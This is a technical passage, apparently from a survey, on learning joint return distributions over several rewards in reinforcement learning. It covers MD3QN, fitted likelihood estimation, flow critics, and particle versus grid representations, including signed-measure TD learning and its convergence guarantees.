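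Zhang and colleagues tested whether the joint distribution helps an agent play six Atari games: AirRaid, Asteroids, Gopher, MsPacman, Pong and UpNDown. They split each game's score into parts without changing the total. In Pong the parts are points won and points lost. In MsPacman they split the score by its size, so a step worth 210 points becomes (10, 0, 0, 200), which separates the 10 points for a bean from the 200 for a monster.

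Zhang and colleagues trained MD3QN, HRA and MMDQN with three random seeds each. MMDQN, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same kind of particles and loss for the total reward alone. In the training curves, MD3QN matched or beat HRA in all six games, but in several games it did not beat MMDQN. HRA learns no distributions, so MD3QN's advantage over it could come from learning distributions of any kind rather than from modelling correlations. The comparison with MMDQN is closer to a test of the joint distribution, and it shows no consistent gain. The game experiments lack a control with a separate distributional critic for each reward source, which Zhang and colleagues ran only in the maze with constraints.

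Zhang and colleagues suspected that good play in Atari might not depend on the joint distribution. The setup may also have contributed, because they did not use "sticky actions", a common option that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random. Without it, the games are nearly deterministic, and an agent that almost always takes its preferred action faces little randomness for a joint distribution to describe. The learned distributions did look plausible. In Gopher, the returns from filling holes and from killing monsters were positively correlated, which Zhang and colleagues explain by the agent's need to remove holes in order to kill the monster. But they measured the error of the learned distributions against real runs only in the mazes, not in Atari.

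### Fitted likelihood estimation

MD3QN has no guarantee about how much data it needs. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) provides one for a different setting, where the agent cannot act and has only transitions recorded under another policy. The aim is to estimate the joint return distribution of a new policy, the test policy, without running it. A hospital might use this approach to evaluate a new treatment rule from past patients' records.

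Fitted likelihood estimation (FLE) works backwards from the last step H of a run. At step H the return is the last reward vector, so FLE fits a probability model to the recorded rewards. At each earlier step h, for each recorded transition (x, a, r, x′), it draws a next action a′ from the test policy and a return vector y from the model fitted for step h + 1, evaluated at (x′, a′). It then stores z = r + y as a sample return for (x, a). FLE fits the new model f by maximum likelihood, maximising the sum of log f(z | x, a) over all stored samples. For discounted runs without a fixed end, FLE uses z = r + γy and refits a single model many times.

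One sample per transition is enough to learn the joint distribution. Suppose the data contain 1,000 transitions from x in the yard, of which 900 are crossings with a discounted return of (9, 0) and 100 are falls with (0, 18). A model that assigns probability p to a crossing and 1 − p to a fall has a log-likelihood of 900 log p + 100 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.9. The fitted model therefore gives falls the correct probability of 0.1 and keeps each run's reward paired with its cost.

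C51 is closely related to FLE because its loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood on a fixed grid. If the reward is a single number and the model is a Gaussian with a fixed width, FLE becomes ordinary regression on mean returns, a standard method for evaluating policies from recorded data.

The main guarantee for runs of H steps is

d_TV(estimate, truth) ≤ √C (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζ_H).

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, and ζₕ is the size of the fitting error at step h on the recorded data. The constant C measures how well the data cover the test policy's behavior, and it is large if the policy often visits situations that are rare in the data. For example, if C = 4, H = 10 and every ζₕ is 0.01, the total variation is at most 0.2. The estimated probability of any event, including joint events such as a failed delivery with damage, is then off by at most 0.2.

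The theorem assumes that each fit succeeds. Wu and colleagues state the algorithm with an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the best model in the chosen class. They point out that an approximate optimum is enough if the fitted model is accurate on the distribution of the recorded data. The theorem reduces the problem to a series of supervised learning tasks, but it does not show that training a neural network will solve them.

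To bound ζₕ itself, Wu and colleagues also assume Bellman completeness, which means that the class of models contains the Bellman target of every model in the class. This assumption is demanding. For example, if each return distribution is a mixture of ten Gaussians and a state has five possible successors, the target can be a mixture of 50 Gaussians, which a class limited to ten does not contain. They show that completeness holds in some special cases, such as problems with finitely many states and actions where the only reward comes at the last step and its distribution is known. They also note that the analysis could allow a small violation of the assumption.

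Under these assumptions, and for a finite class of models, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions. With C = 4 and H = 10 again, about 2.4 million candidate models and a 5% chance that the bound fails, guaranteeing a total variation of 0.1 takes about 32 million transitions, and 0.001 takes about 320 billion. These are worst-case figures, and real problems may need far less data. But estimating the probability of a 1% event requires an error well below 0.01, and guaranteeing that takes a very large amount of data. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound for the CVaR of a single return, in which the total variation is multiplied by 2H/α, or 200 for the worst tenth of ten-step runs.

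For discounted runs, the Bellman operator is not a contraction in total variation distance, so they prove a bound in Wasserstein distance instead. Apart from a factor for coverage, the bound multiplies the fitting error by 2/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is about 63 for γ = 0.9 and 2,000 for γ = 0.99.

One test of FLE used a "combination lock", in which one correct action at each step keeps the agent on a good path and any mistake moves it to a bad path for the rest of the run. The test policy takes a random action with probability 1/7 and the correct action otherwise. The only reward comes at the end. In the single-reward version, which lasted 20 steps, the reward followed a Gaussian centered on 1 on the good path and on −1 on the bad path. At the first step, FLE with a mixture of Gaussians had a total variation error of 0.039, compared with 0.071 for a C51-style grid, 0.292 for FLE with a diffusion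 model, and 0.603 for quantile regression, which stores quantiles instead of probabilities. The Gaussian mixture had an advantage because the true distribution was also a mixture of Gaussians.

With two rewards and ten steps, the good path led to a random point on a ring of radius 2, and the bad path to a Gaussian at the centre. A covariance matrix would also miss the ring shape. At the first step, the diffusion model had the lowest total variation error, 0.357, against 0.438 for the Gaussian mixture and 0.483 for a grid of 900 points. It recovered the ring shape at every plotted step, but an error of 0.357 means that the estimated probability of some events is off by about 0.36. Total variation gives even a slightly blurred ring a large error, because almost none of the blurred probability lies exactly on the curve. The Wasserstein distance would penalise the blur less.

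The experiment is also easier than it looks, because the only reward comes at the last step. FLE never has to add up correlated rewards over time, and at earlier steps it mainly learns the probability of ending up on the good path. FLE also requires a model with a computable likelihood, but Wu and colleagues say they could not obtain the density of their diffusion model, and they estimated the errors from histograms of samples. Diffusion training usually optimises a bound related to the likelihood, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply to it directly.

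### Flow and diffusion critics

Critics based on flow matching, a newer way to train generative models, appeared in 2025 and 2026. A flow critic moves random noise step by step until it becomes a sample return. The network outputs the velocity, or direction and speed, of this movement at each point. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training rule. Training draws noise z₀, a target return y and a random time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + ty on the straight line between z₀ and y. The network learns to predict y − z₀ at that point by minimising the squared error. The rule needs no discriminator or kernel widths.

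The target y has to be a sample, such as r + γ times a return drawn from the critic at the next state. *FlowCritic* (2025) explains that if y were an estimate of the mean return, the model would learn only the mean. A flow critic can draw any number of samples, so it avoids a particle critic's fixed limit on how rare an event can be, though its estimates of rare events may still be inaccurate. *Value Flows* (2025) also aims to avoid the coarseness of fixed grids and finite sets of quantiles.

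These critics model a single return. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a diffusion model, which did better than earlier distributional critics on simulated robots. The flow-matching loss also works for vectors, and *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it for any number of dimensions. With noise (1, −1), target (9, 0) and t = 0.5, for example, the network would learn to output the velocity (8, 1) at the point (5, −0.5). The velocity of the reward could then depend on the current value of the cost, so the model could learn correlations between them. The diffusion version of FLE did something similar for two rewards in 2023, but only with recorded data.

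Online learning is harder because the return distribution changes as the policy improves. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distributional flow critics as largely untested in online training. Sampling is also slow, since each sample takes several passes through the network. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) avoids some of these passes by training a second, faster network to output quantiles of the flow's returns. This shortcut depends on sorting returns from lowest to highest, but vectors have no such order. A joint flow critic would need another way to speed up sampling, and Wu and colleagues note that extending quantile regression to several rewards is not straightforward.

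## How accuracy depends on the number of rewards

Applying the Bellman operator T exactly can make the table of return distributions too large for any computer's memory within a few dozen updates, so practical algorithms store a limited number of points per state. The number of points needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of rewards, d. Wiltzer and colleagues analysed two ways of storing the points, for a fixed policy and known dynamics. Known dynamics means that the algorithm is given the rewards and transition probabilities and does not have to learn them from experience.

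### Why exact updates are impossible

Suppose the table starts with one return vector per state, and any state can lead to any state in one step. After one update, each state has a point for every possible next state. After k updates, it has a point for every possible sequence of k next states, so it can have |X|ᵏ points, where |X| is the number of states. It has fewer only if some sequences give the same return.

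With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and the MMD with α = 1, each update multiplies the error by at most √0.9 ≈ 0.949. A tenfold reduction is guaranteed only after 2 ln 10 / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 43.7 updates, which rounds up to 44. By then the distribution at each state can have 10⁴⁴ points. For the Wasserstein distance, 22 updates are enough, but 10²² points are still far too many. If each state has only two possible next states, 22 updates give about 4 million points per state, which is manageable. Exact iteration is therefore practical only for small problems with little randomness.

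The number of points grows at the same rate for one reward as for ten. The number of rewards starts to matter when an algorithm replaces this large set with a smaller one.

### How the errors add up

Both algorithms follow each application of T with a projection, which replaces the result with a similar distribution that the algorithm can store. Let f be the largest MMD between a distribution and its projection, and let Δₖ be the error of the table after k updates. The projection adds at most f, and T shrinks the earlier error, so

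Δₖ ≤ f + γ^(α/2) Δₖ₋₁.

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives

Δₖ ≤ γ^(αk/2) Δ₀ + f / (1 − γ^(α/2)).

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second remains because every update introduces a new projection error. With α = 1, the second term is at most 19.5 times f for γ = 0.9 and 200 times f for γ = 0.99. Wiltzer and colleagues prove this bound for any projection whose error never exceeds f. The remaining step is to find how f depends on the number of points and the number of rewards.

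### Particles and the randomised update

Suppose every state stores m equally weighted particles, as in MD3QN. Applying T usually produces a distribution that m such particles cannot represent. In the yard example, ten particles at each of the two next states become twenty points at x, ten with weight 0.09 and ten with weight 0.01.

The obvious projection chooses the m positions with the smallest MMD to this result, but Wiltzer and colleagues point out that it has several defects, even with a single particle and α = 1. Suppose the return is (9, 0) or (0, 18) with equal probability. The best position for the particle minimizes the average distance to the two points. This average has the same minimum value, about 10.06, everywhere on the line segment between them, so there is no unique best position.

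If the probabilities are 0.51 for (9, 0) and 0.49 for (0, 18), the best position is exactly (9, 0), and if they are swapped, it is (0, 18). The MMD between these two distributions is 0.09, but the MMD between their projections is 4.49, about fifty times as large. A projection that never increases the distance between two distributions is called a non-expansion, so this one is not a non-expansion. Since T shrinks the distance by only about 5% per update, combining T with the projection does not give a contraction. Banach's theorem then does not apply, and it is unclear whether the updates have a fixed point.

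The best positions are also hard to compute, because placing m particles to summarise a much larger set of points is very similar to clustering. Finding the exact solution can be intractable when m is large.

Wiltzer and colleagues avoid the search by choosing the particles at random. For every state x, their update repeats the following steps m times:

1. Draw a next state X′ from the transition probabilities.
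2. Draw one of the particles currently stored at X′, and call it Z.
3. Place a new particle at r(x) + γZ.

Each new particle is a random draw from the exact result of T. With 200 particles at x in the yard example, an update contains 20 falls on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. With 10 particles, about 35% of updates contain no falls.

The error of such a sample has a simple formula. If Y and Y′ are independent draws from the exact result, the expected squared MMD between that result and m random draws from it is

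E‖Y − Y′‖^α / (2m).

For the yard with α = 1, the average distance between two draws, E‖Y − Y′‖, is 3.62, so the typical MMD is about 0.095 with 200 particles and 0.048 with 800. The number of rewards affects this error only through the distance between draws. If every component has the same range, that distance is at most proportional to √d, so the error grows slowly as rewards are added.

Wiltzer and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee for the whole algorithm. Let every component of the reward lie between 0 and R. After about ln m / (α ln(1/γ)) updates, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

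d^(α/2) R^α / ((1 − γ^(α/2)) (1 − γ)^α √m),

up to factors that are logarithmic in m, the number of states and 1/δ. For m = 200, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, this takes 51 updates. By then the contraction has divided the initial error by at least √m, which makes it about as small as the sampling error.

The guarantee holds only with high probability because each update draws new samples at every state, and any draw can be bad. It covers a fixed number of updates because an algorithm that ran forever would eventually draw a bad sample. The same calculation also bounds the error of the best projection, which is hard to compute. Some possible draw always meets the guarantee, and the best projection is at least as accurate as that draw. Updates that used the best projection would therefore end up within a distance of order 1/√m of the true distributions, though not necessarily at a single fixed point.

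Up to logarithmic factors, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many particles. Exact iteration would need about 10⁴⁴ times as many points in the 10-state example.

### The grid and its projection

A categorical representation stores a probability for each of a fixed set of points. An update moves a point ξ to r(x) + γξ, which generally lies between the fixed points, so the algorithm must redistribute the probability among them. With one reward, C51 splits the probability between the two nearest points. With several rewards, Wiltzer and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimize the MMD to the exact updated distribution.

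Let p be the vector of probabilities on the fixed points ξ₁, ξ₂, and so on. The squared MMD is

pᵀKp − 2pᵀq + constant,

where Kᵢⱼ = k(ξᵢ, ξⱼ), and qⱼ is the average of k(ξⱼ, Y) over outcomes Y of the exact result. The algorithm minimises this expression subject to two constraints, that no probability is negative and that the probabilities sum to one. This is a quadratic program, a standard problem for which efficient solvers exist. It has exactly one solution, because the squared MMD is strictly convex in the probabilities, though not in particle positions.

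On a coarse grid, the projection can assign probability to costs that never occur. Suppose the return is certain to be (9, 0) and the grid consists of the four corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 20) and (10, 20). With α = 1, the projection puts about 0.897 on (10, 0) and 0.097 on (0, 0). The remaining 0.006 goes to the two corners with a cost of 20, which raises the average cost from 0 to 0.12. Projecting the rewards alone onto 0 and 10 would give them probabilities of exactly 0.1 and 0.9 and keep the average reward at 9.

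The grid projection is a non-expansion, meaning it never moves two distributions further apart in MMD. The MMD is the ordinary distance between mean embeddings, and the projection maps each distribution to the nearest one on the grid. The distributions on the grid form a convex set, because a mixture of any two is also a distribution on the grid. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. Distributions represented by m particles do not form a convex set. For example, when m = 1, an even mixture of a particle at (9, 0) and one at (0, 18) needs two particles.

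An update with T followed by the grid projection therefore still contracts the MMD by a factor of γ^(α/2). By Banach's theorem, the updates converge to a unique fixed point from any starting table. This point differs from the true return distributions, but its MMD from them is at most 1 / (1 − γ^(α/2)) times the MMD between the true distributions and their projections.

To bound that last distance, Wiltzer and colleagues divide the range of possible returns into cells with one grid point each. One way to approximate a distribution is to move all the probability in a cell to the cell's grid point. The projection has the smallest MMD of all distributions on the grid, so it must be at least as close as this one. The mesh size is the largest value of ‖y − z‖^α for two points in the same cell, and the resulting bound on the error of the fixed point is

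√(mesh size) / (1 − γ^(α/2)).

It follows that the error goes to zero as the cells shrink. For m points on a uniform grid, the bound becomes

d^(α/4) R^(α/2) / ((1 − γ^(α/2)) (1 − γ)^(α/2) (m^(1/d) − 2)^(α/2)).

The term m^(1/d) is the number of points along each axis, and the 2 allows for values of m that do not fill a complete grid. With one reward and α = 1, the bound falls as 1/√m, which is also the known rate for scalar categorical methods.

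Wiltzer and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with three states and three cumulants, and the computed distributions closely matched the true ones. The distributions also matched when the three cumulants were combined into scalar rewards that the algorithm had not been given.

### Comparing the two rates

With α = 1, the grid bound falls as m^(−1/(2d)) and the particle bound as m^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The MMD with α = 1 grows with the square root of distance, so halving the grid's error requires a spacing four times as fine along every axis, and therefore 4ᵈ times as many points.

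| Rewards | Points for 20 per axis | Increase in grid points to halve the bound | Increase in particles to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 400 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 8,000 | 64 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 160,000 | 256 times | 4 times |

The matrix K in the quadratic program has one entry for every pair of grid points, so it would have 64 million entries for three rewards and 25.6 billion for four. The randomised update does not use this matrix or solve an optimisation problem.

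With d rewards, the grid bound falls as m^(−α/(2d)), which is faster than m^(−1/2) only if α is greater than d. Since α must be below 2, the choice of α can change this comparison only when there is a single reward.

The table compares rates, and the constants in front of them are not comparable. If all rewards become 100 times as large, the MMD with α = 1 and the grid bound both become 10 times as large, but the particle bound becomes 100 times as large. This suggests that the particle bound's dependence on R and d is looser than necessary. The formula for random draws supports this, because it gives an error proportional to at most d^(α/4), while the theorem has d^(α/2).

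Both bounds are also too loose to predict the error at practical sizes. For example, with 10 states, two rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, no two distributions on the range of possible returns can have an MMD above 3.76. With the constants from the proofs and a 5% chance of failure, the particle bound falls below this maximum, and so becomes informative, only at about 10 million particles. The grid bound does so only at about 146,000 points, or 382 per axis.

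How close the grid's error is to its bound depends on the returns. If the return is certain and lies between grid points, the projection error falls at the rate of the bound, m^(−1/(2d)), while a single particle could store that return exactly. If the returns have a smooth density, the errors at neighbouring grid points largely cancel. For two rewards and α = 1, the projection error then falls at least as fast as m^(−3/4), faster than for random particles. The rates in the table are upper limits on the error, so they do not prove that particles are better for any particular problem with two rewards.

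Wiltzer and colleagues recommend the grid for few cumulants, such as one reward and one cost, and expect particles to be more useful for many. With ten rewards, a grid with two points per axis has 1,024 points, and one with 20 per axis has about 10 trillion.

Both algorithms depend on known dynamics, because the quadratic program uses the full transition probabilities and the randomised update needs m independent next states for every state in every round. The particle guarantee therefore does not apply to MD3QN, which learns from one sampled next state at a time.

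### Other distances and rare events

The advantage of particles in high dimensions depends on measuring the error with the MMD. As Debes and Tuytelaars note, Wasserstein distances become harder to estimate from samples as the dimension grows. For returns within a fixed range and d ≥ 3 rewards, the worst-case Wasserstein distance W₁ between a distribution and m random draws from it falls only as m^(−1/d). Halving this distance takes 8 times as many particles for three rewards and 16 times as many for four. Moving each outcome to the nearest point of a uniform grid gives the same rate, so random particles lose their advantage by this measure when approximating a single distribution. The two measures disagree because the MMD gives less weight to fine detail as the number of dimensions grows.

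A small MMD therefore does not rule out errors that matter. In *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation*, Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied when a small kernel error implies a small Wasserstein error. They use Matérn kernels, which distinguish fine detail better than Gaussian kernels do. For a class of sufficiently regular return distributions, they bound the Wasserstein error by a power of the kernel error in the Bellman equation. Gaussian kernels do not satisfy the condition this bound requires. They also warn that computing a tail probability from a mean embedding is generally an ill-posed inverse problem, so a small error in the embedding can cause a large error in the probability.

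Rare events require a minimum number of particles, however many rewards there are. Haußmann and Kandemir tested this in a chain of states with two rewards and a catastrophe whose probability p was as low as 0.002. They found that particle critics need about 10/p particles to locate the catastrophe, or about 2,000 when p is 0.005. At that probability, critics with 128 particles missed it, while one with 2,048 found it. Representing the event at all takes only 1/p particles. A grid can store a probability of 0.005 at a single point, but the positions of its points limit how accurately it can describe the outcome.

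Haußmann and Kandemir also choose next states less randomly, which would improve the randomised update. If a next state has probability p, their method gives it Mp particles, rounded up or down to a whole number, where M is the total number of particles. For the yard with 10 particles, every update then contains exactly one fall, whereas independent draws would miss the fall in 35% of updates. When p is below 1/M, the state gets one particle in some updates and none in others. In a resource-gathering game where the agent died with probability 0.005, the estimate averaged 0.0053 over time with 128 particles. The same sampling method improved every particle critic they tested.

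Their main proposal does not use a fixed number of points. A neural network learns the score of the return distribution, which is the gradient of its log density after noise is added, and a diffusion process uses the score to generate any number of return vectors. The bound on the Wasserstein error of this process has no term for the number of particles or grid points. One part of the bound, the blur from the remaining noise, grows only as √d. Another part is the network's error, which may increase with the number of rewards and which the theorem does not limit. In their checks on trained networks, the bound on the total variation was 4.4 to 34 times the actual value. The method failed on returns concentrated at a few separate points, where particles did better.

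A grid can avoid some of the growth in the table if its points need not cover the whole range of returns evenly. The theorem of Wiltzer and colleagues allows a different, irregular set of points for every state. Mohammadi and colleagues choose their return grid from the data, so its size does not have to grow as nᵈ for n points per axis. The argument behind the mesh-size bound for a single projection requires small cells only where the returns fall. If a robot's energy use and travel time depend almost entirely on the length of its route, its returns lie close to a curve. A grid along this curve needs about as many points as a grid for one reward, if the algorithm can find the curve before it knows the return distribution.

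## Learning a grid representation from samples

The algorithms in the previous section need the transition probabilities. An agent that has only observed transitions can use TD learning instead. After a move from state x to state X′, it builds a one-sample target from the observed reward and the distribution stored at X′. It then projects this target onto the grid and moves the distribution stored at x a small step towards it. With one reward, this procedure has been proved to converge. With two or more, the standard proof fails, and Wiltzer and colleagues repaired it by allowing negative weights on the grid points.

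### Why the proof needs an affine projection

In the yard example, each one-sample target contains only a crossing or only a fall, and the right mixture emerges only from the average over many updates. Before projection, this average is exactly what the Bellman operator T produces. But the algorithm has to project each target before averaging. The standard proof assumes that the order makes no difference, so that the average of the projected targets equals the projection of the average target. This is true if the projection Π is affine, which means that for any two distributions p₁ and p₂ and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

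Π(λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂) = λΠp₁ + (1 − λ)Πp₂.

With one reward and α = 1, the projection is affine. It replaces the cumulative distribution function (the probability of a return at or below each value) with its average over each gap between neighbouring grid points, and averaging is affine. Because a cumulative distribution function never decreases, neither do these averages, so every grid point gets a non-negative weight even without a constraint requiring it.

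With two or more rewards, the weights that minimise the MMD can be negative. Requiring non-negative weights then changes the result by an amount that depends on the whole mixture. Wiltzer and colleagues show this on a 4 × 4 grid with integer coordinates from 0 to 3, using α = 1. The return is (1.5, 1.5) with probability 0.8 and (2.5, 0) with probability 0.2. Projecting (1.5, 1.5) alone puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the four surrounding points. Projecting (2.5, 0) alone puts a weight of about 0.47 on each of (2, 0) and (3, 0), and about 0.03 on each of (2, 1) and (3, 1). The table compares the weighted average of these two projections with the projection of the mixture.

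| Grid point | Average of the projections | Projection of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| (1, 2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (2, 1) | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| (2, 2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (2, 0) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| (3, 1) | 0.01 | 0 |

The other nine points have no weight in either column. (The two column headings are swapped in the paper.) The differences are small, but they don't shrink with more data, because they are differences between averages.

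This breaks the standard proof, but a slightly different argument suggests that TD learning with ordinary probabilities still converges. For any single next state, building the target and projecting it contracts the MMD by a factor of γ^(α/2), because the projection never moves two distributions further apart. Averaging over next states preserves this factor, so the average update is a contraction with its own fixed point. The mesh bound from the previous section applies to this point too, though it generally differs from the point the grid algorithm reaches with known dynamics. Each average update is also no more accurate than projecting the exact mixture, since that projection is by definition the closest distribution on the grid.

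### Allowing negative weights

A signed measure on the grid assigns weights that sum to one but may be negative. Wiltzer and colleagues project each target onto the closest signed measure, and this projection is affine.

The quantity to minimise is still pᵀKp − 2pᵀq, as in the previous section, but the only remaining constraint is that the weights p sum to one. At the minimum, every entry of the gradient 2Kp − 2q must be the same. Otherwise, moving a little weight from a point with a larger entry to a point with a smaller one would reduce the MMD. Calling the common value 2c gives Kp = q + c·1, where 1 is a vector of ones, and therefore

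p = K⁻¹(q + c·1), with c = (1 − 1ᵀK⁻¹q) / (1ᵀK⁻¹1).

Because q is an average over the outcomes of the target, the q of a mixture of two targets is the same mixture of their q's. The formula for p preserves such mixtures, so the projection is affine. The projection also takes little compute, because K⁻¹ is computed only once for each grid, and each projection is then a matrix multiplication instead of a quadratic program.

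The formula requires an invertible K. With the energy-distance kernels, the kernel is zero between the reference point y₀ and any point. If y₀ is a grid point, K therefore has a row of zeros and no inverse. Moving y₀ off the grid solves this without changing the MMD. Wiltzer and colleagues used the origin as y₀ in their experiments, so a grid that includes the origin would need a different y₀ or a solver that handles the constraint directly.

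A grid of three points shows how negative weights arise. Suppose a designer assumes that the delivery robot never both delivers and causes damage, and uses only (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 20). Then a target arrives at (10, 20). Taking this outcome as y₀ makes q zero, and with α = 1 the equations are

22.36p₁ + 16.18p₂ + 6.18p₃ = c
16.18p₁ + 20p₂ + 3.82p₃ = c
6.18p₁ + 3.82p₂ + 10p₃ = c.

When the weights must sum to one, the solution is about −0.079 for (0, 0), 0.333 for (10, 0) and 0.745 for (0, 20). The weight on (0, 0) is negative because that point lies on the far side of the grid from the target. The closest ordinary distribution has weights 0, 0.276 and 0.724.

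Now suppose that half of the targets lie at (0, 0) and half at (10, 20). The signed projections average to 0.461, 0.167 and 0.373, which is also the projection of the exact mixture. All three weights are positive, so this is the closest ordinary distribution too. Projecting each target onto ordinary probabilities first would give an average of 0.5, 0.138 and 0.362, which is wrong because that step removes the negative weight in a single target.

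Signed measures also appear in work on a single reward, for a different reason. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) and *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) use them because a linear function of state features can have negative outputs.

### Convergence and step sizes

The signed measures on the grid form an affine subspace of the space of mean embeddings, and the projection maps each target orthogonally onto it, which never increases distances. The Bellman operator contracts signed measures just as it contracts distributions, so applying it and then the projection contracts the MMD by a factor of γ^(α/2) and has a unique fixed point.

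When the agent moves from X to X′ and receives reward R, the learning rule is

new weights at X = (1 − s) × old weights at X + s × Π(target from R and X′),

where s is the step size. All other states keep their weights. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the table converges to the fixed point with probability 1, provided that for every state

- the step sizes used on visits to that state add up to infinity, and
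- their squares add up to a finite number.

The first condition lets the estimate move as far as needed from a bad starting point, and it also requires the agent to keep visiting every state. The second makes the noise in the estimate shrink to zero. A step size of 1/n on the n-th visit meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, and 1/n² fails the first. Wiltzer and colleagues used a step size of k^(−3/5) at step k in their experiments. Constant step sizes gave similar results but were less stable.

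The proof also has to bound the noise in the targets. Signed weights, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, so large weights could in principle produce ever larger errors. Wiltzer and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance of the target grows no faster than the square of the size of the current estimates.

The fixed point satisfies the same mesh bound as the grid algorithm with known dynamics. Every ordinary distribution on the grid is also a signed measure, so the closest signed measure is at least as close to the true distribution as the closest ordinary distribution is. Converting the final estimate to the closest ordinary distribution requires one quadratic program per state and adds at most the square root of the mesh size to the bound. For γ = 0.9 and α = 1, this raises the coefficient of the square root from 19.5 to 20.5.

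### Negative probabilities

Before this conversion, the estimated probability of an event can be negative. Suppose a state always leads, one step later, to a successful delivery with reward 10 and cost 0. With γ = 0.9, its return is (9, 0). On a grid with rewards of 0, 5 and 10 and costs of 0 and 20, the learned weights converge to about 0.799 on (10, 0), 0.200 on (5, 0) and values close to 0 elsewhere. The weight on (0, 20), a failed delivery with damage, is about −0.0005, and the total estimated probability of no delivery is about −0.0015.

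These errors are small, but the events that matter most for safety have small probabilities too. Negative weights are also a problem for CVaR, because the cumulative function of a signed measure can decrease, so a quantile may not be unique.

Setting the negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest is simpler than solving a quadratic program, but it is less accurate in MMD. In the three-point example it gives 0, 0.309 and 0.691, while the closest distribution is 0, 0.276 and 0.724. The agent should keep the signed weights for learning and convert only a copy when a probability is needed, because converting the stored weights after every update would bring back the non-affine projection.

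### How many samples it takes

The convergence theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, gave the first such rates for signed-measure TD learning. If the algorithm samples states independently, then for a small target error ε in MMD it needs of the order of

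1 / (p_min (1 − γ)^(1+α) ε²)

updates, where p_min is the probability of sampling the rarest state. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the kernel and the number of rewards. With α = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, that factor is at most proportional to √d for d rewards. Halving the error takes four times as many updates, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 100 times as many. The same leading term applies to an agent that learns from one continuing run, which also needs enough time to reach every state. Kaya and Hashemi prove matching lower bounds, so no other method could improve the leading term by more than logarithmic and kernel-dependent factors.

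The updates use a constant step size, so the estimates do not converge to a single point. The error levels off at a value whose square is roughly proportional to the step size, so the target error determines how small the step size must be.

The number of grid points does not appear in the rate, but the grid must be fine enough to reach the target error, and a larger grid makes every update take more computation. For two rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and an MMD error of 0.5, their condition requires every possible return to be within 0.00625 of a grid point. A uniform grid then needs about 1.3 million points, or about 2.7 billion for three rewards. A coarser grid may do well in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But with several rewards, computation is more likely than data to be the limit.

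### Grid and particle learning compared

Wiltzer and colleagues compared signed-measure TD learning with a tabular version of the particle method that Zhang and colleagues use in MD3QN. The tabular version stores each state's particles without a neural network and moves them down the gradient of the squared MMD to a one-sample target. This gradient is unbiased and the method needs no projection, so it avoids the problem of the non-affine projection.

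Wiltzer and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 randomly generated decision processes with two cumulants. After training, they drew random weighted sums of the cumulants as reward functions, which neither algorithm had seen before, and compared the predicted return distribution for each with the true one. This is a reasonable test of the joint distribution, because the distributions of all weighted sums together determine it.

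The particle method did well with few particles but improved little with more, while the grid method became much more accurate as the number of points grew. In one process with 400 points or particles per state, the grid weights closely matched the true joint distribution, while the particles clustered in some areas or got stuck in regions of low probability.

A uniform grid grows rapidly with the number of cumulants, so Wiltzer and colleagues placed the grid points at random when they used three. The grid method could still beat the particle method, but it needed many more points.

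Wiltzer and colleagues attribute the plateau to local minima, because the squared MMD is not convex in the particle positions. The clustering of the particles fits this explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out slow training. The gradient for each particle is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of particles, so with the same step size, each of 400 particles moves about 40 times more slowly than each of 10. The reported step-size schedule contains no factor for m. Starting the particles at samples from the true distribution would help separate the two explanations. If the particles stayed accurate, that would suggest a problem with reaching the solution rather than with the solution itself.

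Either way, the plateau comes from how the particles are updated, not from how many a state can store. The randomised update in the previous section also uses equally weighted particles, but the bound on its error keeps falling as their number grows. It draws a new set of particles at each update, so it cannot get stuck.

### A neural version

A table of weights works only for a limited number of states. Wiltzer and colleagues also trained a convolutional neural network that takes an image and outputs the signed weights on a fixed grid. They project only the targets, using a solver, and do not pass gradients through the projection.

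In their example, a car drives around an obstacle to a parking space. The first cumulant is the car's sideways position, and the second is 1 when the car is parked and 0 otherwise. The recorded trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and right symmetrically, so the mean return of the first cumulant is zero. A policy that drove straight through the obstacle would have the same mean. The learned distribution distinguishes the two policies because it puts its weight on the two sides, not in the middle. The marginal distribution of the first cumulant's return would also distinguish them, so the example does not show a need for the joint distribution.

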